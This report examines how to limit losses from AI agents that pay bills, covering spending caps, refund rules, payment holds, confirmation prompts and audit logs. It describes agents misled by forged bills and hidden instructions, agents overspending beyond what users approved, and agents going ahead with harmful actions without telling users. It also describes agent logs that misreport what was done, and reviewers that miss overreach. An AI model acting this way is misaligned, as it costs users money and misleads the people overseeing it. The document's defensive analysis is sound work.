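A virtual card is a card number that the issuer creates for a particular purpose, with its own limits on the merchant, the amount and the dates. The tenant could have one that works only at City Electric, for up to $200 a month. Companies have used such cards for years to pay suppliers. In PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026), Ryan Taylor of the payments company WEX suggests that the same controls could solve one of the hardest problems with AI agents. WEX sells virtual cards, so it has an interest in this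 answer, but the controls run outside the agent, where a misled model cannot change them.

The card still draws on the tenant's main account or credit line, so much more than $200 may be at risk if somebody sets the limit wrongly or the issuer fails to apply it. A separate account is safer in this respect because the tenant's other money is not in it.

Holding money separately is less attractive for a company. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents should have controlled access to existing funds rather than money of their own. A company that gave 1,000 agents $400 each would tie up $400,000. A tenant gives up very little by setting aside $400, although a payment will fail if an unusually high bill exceeds the balance.

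### What limits miss

A $200 cap does not stop a $180 payment to an impostor, and even a harmless-looking change of seller can go beyond what the customer agreed to. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier, the payment is within the card's limit but outside the approval. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) likewise distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge.

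The right payee can also charge too much. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting fraud against paying agents, describes a seller that has the correct web address and payment address and delivers a real service, but charges 30% above its own listed price. Identity checks don't catch this because the seller's identity is genuine. With a 30% overcharge, a $150 bill comes to $195, still below the tenant's cap.

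An agent can also overspend through individually acceptable payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, explains that repeated, split or carefully timed payments can together exceed what the user intended, even though each passes its own check. A daily or monthly spending limit catches much of this, but not an unwanted $9 subscription that stays within the limit every month, because the limit applies only to the amount spent.

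The formula includes all the money the agent can reach, so a $500 overdraft raises B from $5,000 to $5,500, and a credit card adds its whole unused credit line. But an agent that can take on new debt, by accepting a loan or choosing to pay in instalments at a checkout, may leave the tenant owing thousands without making any payment above the cap.

An agent that cannot withdraw money from a brokerage account can still lose it by trading. If an agent manages $5,000 and each round of buying and selling costs 1% in fees and price differences, 50 rounds with the whole balance would leave about $3,025, a loss of $1,975. Keeping the agent's money in a separate balance limits this loss only if the agent cannot borrow to invest or sell shares it does not own, because those trades can lose more than the account holds.

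### Undo, recall and refund

People call a payment reversible when they can get their money back, but this can happen in three ways.

A technical undo takes the money back without asking the recipient. A recall is a request for the recipient to return it, which the recipient or their bank may refuse. In a third-party refund, the customer is compensated by a bank, an insurer or the agent's provider. A payment is final once it can no longer be taken back without the recipient's consent.

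A customer can be entitled to a refund even when a payment is final. Payments on the two US instant payment networks, RTP (run by The Clearing House) and FedNow (run by the Federal Reserve), are irrevocable. But Benton (2025) explains in *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* that if a FedNow payment was unauthorised, the customer's bank may have to refund the customer even though it has no right to recover the money from the other bank.

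The table shows the main route for each type of payment. It omits the refunds that a US bank may also owe for unauthorised Zelle and instant payments.

| Payment type | Deadline | Grounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 60 days after the first statement that shows the charge | Unauthorised use, goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed, billing mistakes | The card issuer |
| Debit card | 60 days after the statement | Unauthorised payment, or a bank error such as a wrong amount | The customer's bank |
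| US bank debit (ACH) | Reversal: 5 banking days after settlement. Customer's dispute: about 60 days | Reversal: duplicate, or wrong payee, amount or date. Dispute: the customer did not authorise the debit or its terms | Reversal: the company that collected the money, or its bank. Dispute: the customer's bank |
| Instant payment (RTP) | None once the payment is accepted, but the sender's bank can ask for the money back | Any reason | The recipient's bank |
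| Zelle | Until the recipient enrols | Any reason | The sender, and after enrolment only the recipient |
| Wire | Until a bank accepts the order | Any reason before acceptance; afterwards only by agreement or under the wire system's rules | The bank that accepted the order |
| UK Faster Payments | 13 months for a scam claim | A fraudster deceived the customer | The customer's payment firm |
| Stablecoin | None | None | The recipient |
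| Securities trade | Until the order executes; afterwards usually 30 minutes | Any reason before execution; afterwards only a clearly erroneous price | The customer, then the exchange |

A credit card gives the customer the most time and the widest choice of grounds to dispute a charge. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, the issuer must settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. For debit cards, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* lists incorrect transfers as errors, but not dissatisfaction with a purchase.

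ACH reversals come closest to a technical undo. Stockman Bank's *Reversals* explains that the payee must be told about the reversal but does not have to authorise it. *Reversals and Enforcement*, from Nacha, which sets the ACH rules, lists a wrong amount among the permitted grounds. If the tenant's bank had sent City Electric $1,800 by ACH, it could therefore try to reverse the full $1,800 and then send the correct $180, provided it accepted the agent's misreading as an error in the amount. But Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) notes that the receiving bank does not have to process a reversal and may return it for insufficient funds, so a reversal can fail if an impostor has already emptied the account.

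With RTP, the sender's bank can only request the money back. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2023) explains that the recipient's bank normally has ten banking days to answer and does not have to return the money or consider a second request for the same payment. Zelle's *Help Center* says customers can cancel a payment only if the recipient has not yet enrolled, and an impostor waiting for $180 will almost certainly have done so.

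Under *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, Illinois's version of a uniform law, a customer can cancel a wire after the bank has accepted it only if the bank agrees or a rule of the wire system allows it. If an agent buys shares by mistake, the customer can usually sell them, but the sale is a new trade at the current market price and doesn't reverse the purchase.

### The share recovered

The formula can be extended to include what the customer gets back:

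```
L = W × (1 − r)
```

L is the customer's final loss, and r is the share of the transferred money that is recovered, from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent overpays City Electric by $600 and sends $300 in stablecoins to an impostor. If City Electric returns the $600 and the impostor returns nothing, r is $600/$900, or two thirds, and L is $300.

Slow detection does harm in two ways, because it raises W and can also lower r. For example, a tenant may still be able to have a wrong ACH payment reversed if they notice it after two days, but not after two weeks.

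UK figures show how much r can vary even under one refund scheme. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* reports that the reimbursement rate for scams in which people authorised the payment rose from 54% to 65% after refunds became mandatory, and reached 97% for claims the scheme covers. The Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard (PSR, 2026) shows that 89% of the value of reimbursable claims was refunded for the first quarter of 2026, and that refunds totalled £249.6 million over twelve months. The figures differ partly because the PSR counts claims by closing date, while the independent review counts scams by payment date.

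A customer who lost £900 would be left £315 short at a reimbursement rate of 65% and £27 short at 97%. These rates are averages, and individual customers tend to get nearly everything or nothing. FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed* reports that only 188,000 of about 269,000 claims were within the scheme, and that firms rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care. Cryptocurrency payments are also outside the scheme, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Anyone planning for the worst case should therefore set r at 0 unless a specific rule covers the payment.

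The agent's provider could also promise a refund. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers make precise promises, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list, and back them with money held in an automated contract on a blockchain. The agent's software keeps a record of its actions that the provider cannot alter unnoticed. A user who finds a broken promise files a claim with a deposit, and an independent verifier checks the record. If the provider does not produce the record within three days, the user wins the claim.

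In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded approvals and other relevant details in a structured form, with false alarms in 7.4% of cases. The payout is a fixed sum regardless of the user's actual loss. It also comes from a limited reserve, so an attack on thousands of users at once could leave some waiting for payment.

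### Delays that make a payment reversible

A bank can make an irreversible payment reversible for a while by not sending it immediately. It might hold the first payment to any new payee for a day, or impose a cooling-off period before a higher limit takes effect. If the customer can cancel a payment during a hold of H days, the worst-case loss becomes:

```
W = min(B, max(0, T − H) × min(P, n × c))
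```

With the $300 daily cap and three days until the tenant notices, a one-day hold reduces the worst-case loss from $900 to $600, because the tenant can still cancel the last day's payments. A three-day hold reduces it to zero. A hold helps most when it lasts longer than the customer usually takes to notice. If the hold covers only new payees, City Electric still gets its $180 on time, while a payment to the impostor waits.

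A staged transfer tests the account with a small sum first. The tenant could send $1 to a new account number, call City Electric on the number printed on an old bill to ask whether it arrived, and only then send the other $179. The call matters because an impostor who received the $1 would confirm it by email.

The recipient's bank can add a delay too. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures*, that bank can "accept without posting", meaning the payment settles between the banks but the recipient cannot use the money yet. The bank generally has until midnight Eastern Time on the next business day to release the money or return it. This option is mainly for keeping money from people under US sanctions. PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* reports that 11 commenters, including a trade association and a consumer group, asked the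 Federal Reserve to make the right to delay more explicit. The tenant cannot trigger the delay, but the delay could give the tenant's bank time to warn the impostor's bank.

There is little good evidence on how much delaying payments reduces fraud. UK banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 extra hours since October 2024, when mandatory refunds also began. Scam losses then fell, but Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* excludes the law on delayed payments from its scope, so it does not show how much the delays contributed.

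The drawbacks of holds are easier to see. A hold can make a first rent payment late, and a day's delay can change the price of a share purchase. In *Fraud in Focus*, testimony to Congress for the National Consumer Law Center, Sanchez-Adams (2025) warns that overaggressive fraud systems can shut innocent customers out of their accounts and money. Sanchez-Adams asks for clear timelines for restoring access and for a requirement that banks investigate a wrongly frozen account as they would a payment error. A short hold on new payees that customers know about and can plan around seems much easier to justify than an unexplained freeze.

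### Agents that undo their own actions

Some researchers want agents to work out for themselves which actions they can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's state (its context and beliefs) from the state of the outside world. Software can always restore the agent's state by discarding part of the conversation, but whether the outside world can be restored depends on the action. Restoring the tenant's agent to its state before it paid the impostor would not recover the $180, and the agent might pay it again.

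*AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so the agent can try something different. This works well for files in an environment the software controls, but a bank transfer happens outside it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that the ability to undo payments or deletions is rarer still. Most of these systems do not record which actions followed from a false memory, so nobody could identify which payments to recover.

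A more modest aim is to have the software recognise an irreversible action before the agent takes it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes:

- no effect;
- restorable to the earlier state;
- compensable at a known cost;
- hard to recover;
- irreversible.

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) were labelled irreversible and only 31 restorable. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the original label, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. If the new ratings are more accurate, many tools' actions are harder to undo than the original labels suggest.

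Their experiments also show that an undo can do harm. In one, an agent edited a file, and someone else later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An agent that restored last week's version of a shared household budget could likewise erase changes other people had made since then.

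*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it. People first list which tools reverse which others, and at what cost. The software then scores the planned action from 0 to 1, based on the step that is hardest to undo, and refuses anything below 0.80. For example, if cancelling a booking would restore everything except a substantial fee, the booking might score 0.70, and the agent could not make it.

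Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six AI models on simulated customer service tasks. On airline tasks, it raised the average score of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. But across all three kinds of task, it improved only eight of 18 combinations of model and task. It generally hurt the stronger models, and the largest drop was 0.24 points, for one model on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues caution that the score measures completed tasks, not harm prevented. Even so, the result suggests that refusing every action that is hard to undo is a poor rule for a capable agent, because some of those actions, such as paying a bill, are what the tenant asked for.

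### Should agents use only reversible payments?

A less drastic rule would let agents pay, but only by methods that let the customer dispute a payment. This clearly helps when the seller is unfamiliar. According to the CFPB, a credit card customer who reports a billing error does not have to pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, and the issuer cannot report the customer as delinquent for withholding it. After a bank transfer, the customer has to recover money that has already left the account.

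The rule would protect the customer less than it seems to, because customers can dispute a payment only on certain grounds, and the table does not list an agent's misunderstanding as one of them. Even a credit card would therefore probably not help with the overpaid electricity bill. The rule could also be hard to follow. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, so those customers' agents cannot use the payment method with the strongest dispute rights this way.

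Merchants have good reasons to want payments to be final. If a payment is reversed six weeks after a shop ships a laptop, the shop can lose both the laptop and the money. Sila's *Real-Time Payments and the Power of Irrevocability* notes that customers can dispute ACH payments for up to 60 days, which exposes sellers to fraud, makes their cash flow uncertain and requires staff to handle disputes. Sila sells payment services, but these costs are real, and merchants can pass them on through higher prices. Ordinary people who sell things need final payments too. If the tenant's agent sells a sofa and hands it over, a buyer who can reverse the payment may end up with both the sofa and the money.

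Easy refunds also invite abuse. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) uses the term first-party fraud for customers who falsely claim to be victims, for example to get a refund. A customer with an agent could order something, receive it and then blame the software for the purchase. Hua and colleagues accept a similar risk in their scheme, which pays users who deliberately trick an agent into breaking a promise, because they believe an agent should keep its promises whatever its user does. The scheme allows only one payout per promise in each session, which limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive.

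The UK experience suggests that abuse need not overwhelm a refund scheme. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that scam losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21% after refunds became mandatory, and that the requirement gave payment firms stronger reasons to invest in prevention. The regulator saw no evidence of significant moral hazard, where customers become more careless because they expect a refund. Frontier Economics judges in *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* that the fall in fraud probably outweighed the costs to payment firms and any shift of fraud to other channels, although the long-term effects remain uncertain. This evidence concerns people who were deceived, and a customer's claim about what they told an agent may be harder to check than a claim about a scam call, so abuse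 could be worse with agents.

The UK scheme also refunds customers without taking money from honest merchants, because the payment firms bear the cost and the original payment stays final. This answers much of the merchants' objection, but US banks have little reason to volunteer to pay for the mistakes of agents they did not choose.

The evidence favors restricting irreversible payments over banning them. An agent could make such payments to companies the customer has paid before, within a low daily cap or from a small separate balance, and pay everyone else by a method with dispute rights. For example, it could send City Electric $180 by instant transfer, since the company would probably return an overpayment anyway, but it could not send an instant transfer to an unfamiliar account number on a new bill.

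## Confirmation by the user

Confirmation means that the user approves an action before it takes effect. A new account number on a bill is a good reason for an agent to ask for confirmation. A tenant who reads the request carefully might refuse to pay an impostor, even when the payment is within the spending limit. However, experiments show that people often approve requests they should refuse.

### What the user approves

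A user can approve an agent's work in three ways:

- by plan: the user approves a list of steps before the agent starts;
- by action: the agent asks before each step that changes something;
- by threshold: the agent asks only about actions that meet a condition, such as a payment over $200 or to a new payee.

For the electricity bill, the plan might be "find the November bill, pay it and email the receipt to the landlord". The tenant can check that this is the right task, but the plan contains no amount or account number because the agent has not opened the bill yet. If the tenant had to approve each action, they would see the $180 payment, and later the email with its attachment. If the agent had to ask only about payments above $200, it could pay the impostor $180 without asking. If it had to ask before paying anyone new, the tenant would see that payment first, and the usual payment to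 City Electric could still go ahead without approval.

Some agents ask for approval only when they have finished the whole task, which is too late to stop a payment. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and corrected their mistakes. Of these participants, 81% preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end, and tasks with these earlier checks took 13.54% less time. The experiment did not measure financial harm.

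### Who decides when to ask

A confirmation prompt is a weaker safeguard if the agent's own model decides whether to show it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model asked before 91.0% of relevant actions in tests, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before 100% of financial transactions. These are good results, but a hidden instruction might cause a model to act as if the user had already agreed. A model can also lose an instruction to wait, as Summer Yue's email agent seems to have done.

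The model also has to recognise when there is something to ask about. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a fact on one page made the final action harmful. When the task required visiting that page, agents using a DeepSeek model received the fact in every run, but 39–87% of runs still ended in the harmful action, depending on where the fact appeared. Agents that went ahead rarely told the user.

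A bank or wallet can instead enforce the confirmation prompt by holding the payment until the user approves it, regardless of the model's output. The human approval that Bank of America wants would require this kind of check. A bank cannot do the same for emails, because they don't pass through its systems.

Software can also require the user to be present. At launch, ChatGPT agent paused on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This keeps the user nearby but does not ensure that they read what is on the screen.

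### Dynamic linking

In the UK and the EU, strong customer authentication for online payments includes a rule called dynamic linking. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the customer's approval must produce a code valid only for that amount and payee.

In one common design, the bank's phone app holds a secret key. When a user approves a payment of £180 to City Electric, the app calculates a code from the key, the amount, the payee's account number and a number it uses only once. The bank repeats the calculation for the payment it is about to send and refuses the payment if the two codes differ.

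If the agent changes the amount from £180 to £1,800 after the tenant has approved the payment, or an attacker swaps the account number, the bank's calculation gives a different code and the payment fails. But if the agent misreads the bill and submits £1,800 in the first place, a tenant who approves without reading the screen produces a valid code for that amount.

A convincing false bill gets through in a similar way. The agent submits a £180 payment to the impostor's account, and the tenant approves it. The codes match because the payment has not changed since the tenant approved it.

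British banks and many in the EU also compare the payee's name with the name on the account. If the account for "City Electric" belongs to a private individual, the tenant sees a warning. An impostor may avoid the warning by opening an account for a company with a similar name, or by claiming on the bill that a "billing partner" collects the payments.

### How many bad requests people catch

Researchers studied careless approval long before AI agents. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Browser warnings were sometimes more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million of these warnings. Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of warnings about malware and phishing, while Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security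 certificate.

The best figures on how users respond to AI agents' confirmation prompts come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone do not prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. Experiments that plant bad requests are more informative.

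Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic jobs, such as answering email, using an agent that an attacker had manipulated, and then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an AI agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond its instructions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a rule the user had set.

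| Experiment | What people saw | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The command | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | A general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Li and colleagues | A reminder with every response | 20.0% |
| Li and colleagues | An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% |
| Yan | A plain description of every action | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 45.0% |
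| Hossain and colleagues | The action's consequence, with evidence | 75.8% |

In the two experiments with the highest rates, judging requests was the main task and many of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers encountered one bad request while doing other work, which is closer to ordinary use. But they had no files of their own to lose, and Anthropic offers an automatic alternative to these prompts. A tenant checking a payment from their own account might do better than 13.6%, but assuming they would catch 80% would be optimistic.

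People can also trust an agent's account of its work over the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log. In a later study, a clearer display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

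Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages designed to manipulate visitors, and in 14 of 16 tasks people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. However, they concentrated on the agent's route and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### The argument that confirmation fails at scale

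Critics of confirmation argue that useful agents produce more requests than people can read. Users then pay less attention and either click through the prompts or turn on automatic approval, which leaves nobody checking the agent.

The claim about the number of requests holds better for some jobs than for others. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, of which 720 would have needed a person's approval. Everyday errands need fewer approvals. In the tests of PAuth by Sharma and colleagues, 44 of 100 tasks required at least three calls to a service, and 26 required at least five. The tenant would need to approve only one payment and one email, so the claim is much weaker for a single bill than for programming.

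There is good evidence that users pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a sign of habituation, the tendency to respond less to something familiar. But they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so habituation cannot be the whole explanation. Some testers may not have understood the command or may have trusted the agent, and showing them fewer prompts would not fix that.

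Many users turn to automatic approval. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents. Thirteen chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. Because the sample includes only failures, it does not show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

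The argument is convincing against asking about everything. It leaves open whether a few well-chosen prompts would work.

### Asking less often and more clearly

With risk-based prompts, the agent carries out routine actions without asking and requests confirmation only for unusual or harmful ones. One way to do this is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and require confirmation only for actions outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

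A second AI model can then review the remaining actions. OpenAI's reviewer approved 713 of the 720 Codex actions and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and the user received only three questions.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total to 943. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach, however, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%, mostly because it treated the user's words as permission for more than they covered.

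A bank can use simpler rules for payments, such as asking about every new payee. Letting customers write the rules may not help much. In one part of Yan's experiment, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who had to decide on every action. The comparison does not prove that writing rules makes people careless, because the participants with rules were asked only about actions they had marked "ask".

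Prompts can also state the consequence of an action instead of only asking "Allow this action?" In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hidden instruction makes it copy the full invoices into the file. An ordinary prompt shows a permitted recipient and a harmless-looking file name. The improved prompt quotes the user's restriction and explains that the file contains the raw invoice rows.

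Most of the improvement in that experiment came from giving people more facts. People approved 32.5% of bad requests when they saw a chronological log of the same facts, compared with 24.2% when they saw the statement of consequences, and the difference could be due to chance. With the fuller prompt, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved 85.8% of legitimate requests instead of 91.7%.

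A bank can ask the user to approve a payment on a separate phone. An agent that controls the user's laptop might press an approval button on the laptop itself, but not one on the phone. The phone can also show the bank's own description of the payment, so the user does not have to rely on the agent's.

The bank could also ask a trusted contact, such as a relative, to approve large or unusual payments. The British bank Monzo introduced an option like this in 2024. A contact who has not seen the forged bill may be more willing to question the payment. But the contact learns about the tenant's finances and can delay an urgent payment, and a controlling partner could abuse the role.

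### Five prompts a month instead of 100

Suppose an agent makes 100 payments a month, and ten of the 1,200 payments in a year are bad. The bank could ask the tenant about every payment, or only about the five most suspicious each month. The share of bad payments stopped is:

```
share stopped = s × c
```

Here s is the share of bad payments that trigger a prompt, and c is the share of those that the tenant refuses.

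| Prompts a month | Bad payments that trigger a prompt | Share refused | Bad payments that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 20% | 8 |

If the tenant catches 80% of the bad payments they are asked about, however many prompts they get, five prompts save a lot of effort but cannot be safer than 100, and they are less safe if the bank's selection misses even one bad payment. Five prompts can be safer only if seeing 100 a month would make the tenant less attentive. If the tenant would catch only 20% when shown all 100, five prompts are safer as long as the bank selects more than a quarter of the bad payments (20% ÷ 80%).

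The evidence on whether fewer prompts make people more attentive is mixed. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that long runs of prompts greatly reduce attention. But in Yan's experiment, an automatic reviewer cut one group's prompts from 18 to 10 while still showing them all seven unrequested actions. That group refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.7% in the group that saw every action. The cut did not make people more careful, though it may have been too small to matter.

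### When the agent repeats a false claim

A clear, well-timed prompt can still mislead the user if the agent has accepted a seller's false claim. Suppose the tenant asks an agent to buy a heater. A seller offers one model for $60 and another for $110, but falsely lists the cheaper one as sold out. The agent asks: "The $60 heater is sold out. Buy the $110 model instead?" The agent has told the tenant what will happen and why, and the tenant has no obvious reason to refuse.

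In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a manipulated travel tool inflated a competitor's price so that the agent would recommend the attacker's preferred company. Dynamic linking does not help here, because the amount and the seller are correct, and a second device would show the same purchase. Users could discover the manipulation only by checking the competitor's price elsewhere.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent reads. This prevents a persuasive explanation from influencing the reviewer, but it also hides where a detail came from, so the reviewer could not recognise the false claim about the heater.

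Hossain and colleagues build their prompts from a separate record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's summary. Such a record could show that only the seller's page supports a claim, but not whether the claim is true. They warn that people may trust a confident but incorrect summary, and propose testing whether reviewers notice deliberately inserted errors.

Louck and colleagues propose an additional question about spending that does not come from the agent, so it could still alert the tenant to the extra $50. The tenant might then look for the $60 heater at another shop, but the prompt cannot make them do so.

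The bank's payment records can help the tenant detect the counterfeit electricity bill. If the tenant has paid City Electric by bank transfer before, the prompt could read: "You have never paid this account. Your last five payments to City Electric went to a different one." The forged bill cannot change this warning, because the warning comes from the bank's records. The tenant can then check by calling the number on an old bill. A tenant who is paying City Electric for the first time has no earlier account to compare, and would need to find the company's number independently of the new bill.

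## Audit logs, alerts and revocation

Even a well-designed confirmation prompt will let some wrong payments through. The account holder then has to notice the mistake, show how it happened and stop the agent from making another. Alerts help them notice it, an audit log (a dated record of what the agent did) provides the evidence, and revocation withdraws the agent's access so that its next action fails.

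### What a useful log contains

The tenant's bank statement would show a payment of $1,800 to City Electric, but not the reason for it. To explain the payment, a log needs to record the tenant's instruction, what the agent read, what it decided, what it did, the result, and which agent acted for whom. It might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Tenant: "Pay my electricity bill and email the receipt to my landlord." | What did the tenant ask for? |
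| 10:00:06 | Bill-paying agent 7 starts work for the tenant under permission 12, version 3. | Which agent acted, for whom, and with what authority? |
| 10:01:02 | Agent opens City Electric's bill: "Amount due $180.00. Last 12 months $1,800.00." | Was the bill wrong, or did the agent misread it? |
| 10:01:09 | Agent sets the amount to $1,800.00. No approval requested. | Where did the error begin, and did the tenant approve it? |
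| 10:01:15 | Agent sends request 5521: pay City Electric $1,800.00. | Did the agent or the bank get the amount wrong? |
| 10:01:17 | Bank confirms request 5521. Balance: $3,200.00. | Did the money leave the account? |
| 10:01:40 | Agent emails the receipt to the landlord. | Who received the tenant's information? |

Request 5521 was for $1,800, so the tenant has to ask City Electric to return the overpayment or try to claim against the agent's provider. The copy of the bill supports a claim against the provider because it shows that City Electric stated the correct amount. If the request had been for $180 and the bank had sent $1,800, the bank would have to correct its error.

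The same log could also hurt the tenant's case, because the instruction contains no amount.

Ordinary software should write the audit log entries, not the agent's language model. A model can describe a step it never completed or give a plausible but wrong reason for a decision. Documents, requests and replies are much better evidence of what happened than the model's account.

### Who keeps each record

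| Record | What it contains | Who could alter it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider's log | The instruction, documents, decisions and requests | The provider | The provider, and the tenant if the provider allows it |
| Bank's record | The login or token, amount, payee and time | The bank | The bank, and the tenant in part |
| Signed receipt, as in AP2 | The amount, payee and outcome | Nobody, without invalidating the signature | Anyone with a copy |

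If the agent runs on the tenant's laptop, the tenant keeps the provider's part of the record and could edit it, so the bank has some reason to doubt that part.

A hash chain makes changes to an audit log easier to detect. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A provider that controls the whole log could hide a change by recalculating the later hashes, but the customer or the bank could detect this if the provider had regularly sent them the latest hash. Even then, the chain can't reveal entries that were false when written or actions that were never logged.

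The records also need to match. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find that no single standard for sharing logs between organisations is widely used. They also note that an agent's actions through the Model Context Protocol can be split across separate logs for each tool, with nothing linking an action to the consent behind it. The permission number and request number in the tenant's log would provide that link if the bank also recorded them.

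South warns that services commonly log an agent's actions as if the user had taken them. A token naming both the user and the agent would fix this. South also points to FAPI, a security standard for high-risk connections such as bank transfers, which has strict rules on logging consent. A log that followed those rules would show what the tenant agreed to at the bank, but not what the tenant later told the agent.

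The Clearing House held a panel on this problem at its annual conference in November 2026. PYMNTS reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Applying that rule requires evidence of what the instructions were, and the best evidence is usually in the log of the provider facing the claim. Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme addresses this by letting the user win if the provider doesn't produce its record.

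The payments industry has not agreed on how to recognise agents' transactions or establish who is responsible when one goes wrong. In May, Digital Transactions (2026) reported that the U.S. Payments Forum, a trade group of banks, merchants and payment companies, was still discussing both questions.

### Alerts

An audit log can support a claim, though it prevents nothing by itself. It can also help someone notice a mistake sooner, but only if they check it. It can deter people who know it may be checked, such as a customer tempted to buy a laptop and then blame the agent for the purchase. It is unlikely to deter a criminal who sends fake invoices from abroad.

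A real-time alert, such as a message to the tenant's phone whenever the agent makes a payment, means the tenant doesn't have to remember to check the log. The sooner the tenant stops the agent, the less money it can move under a daily cap.

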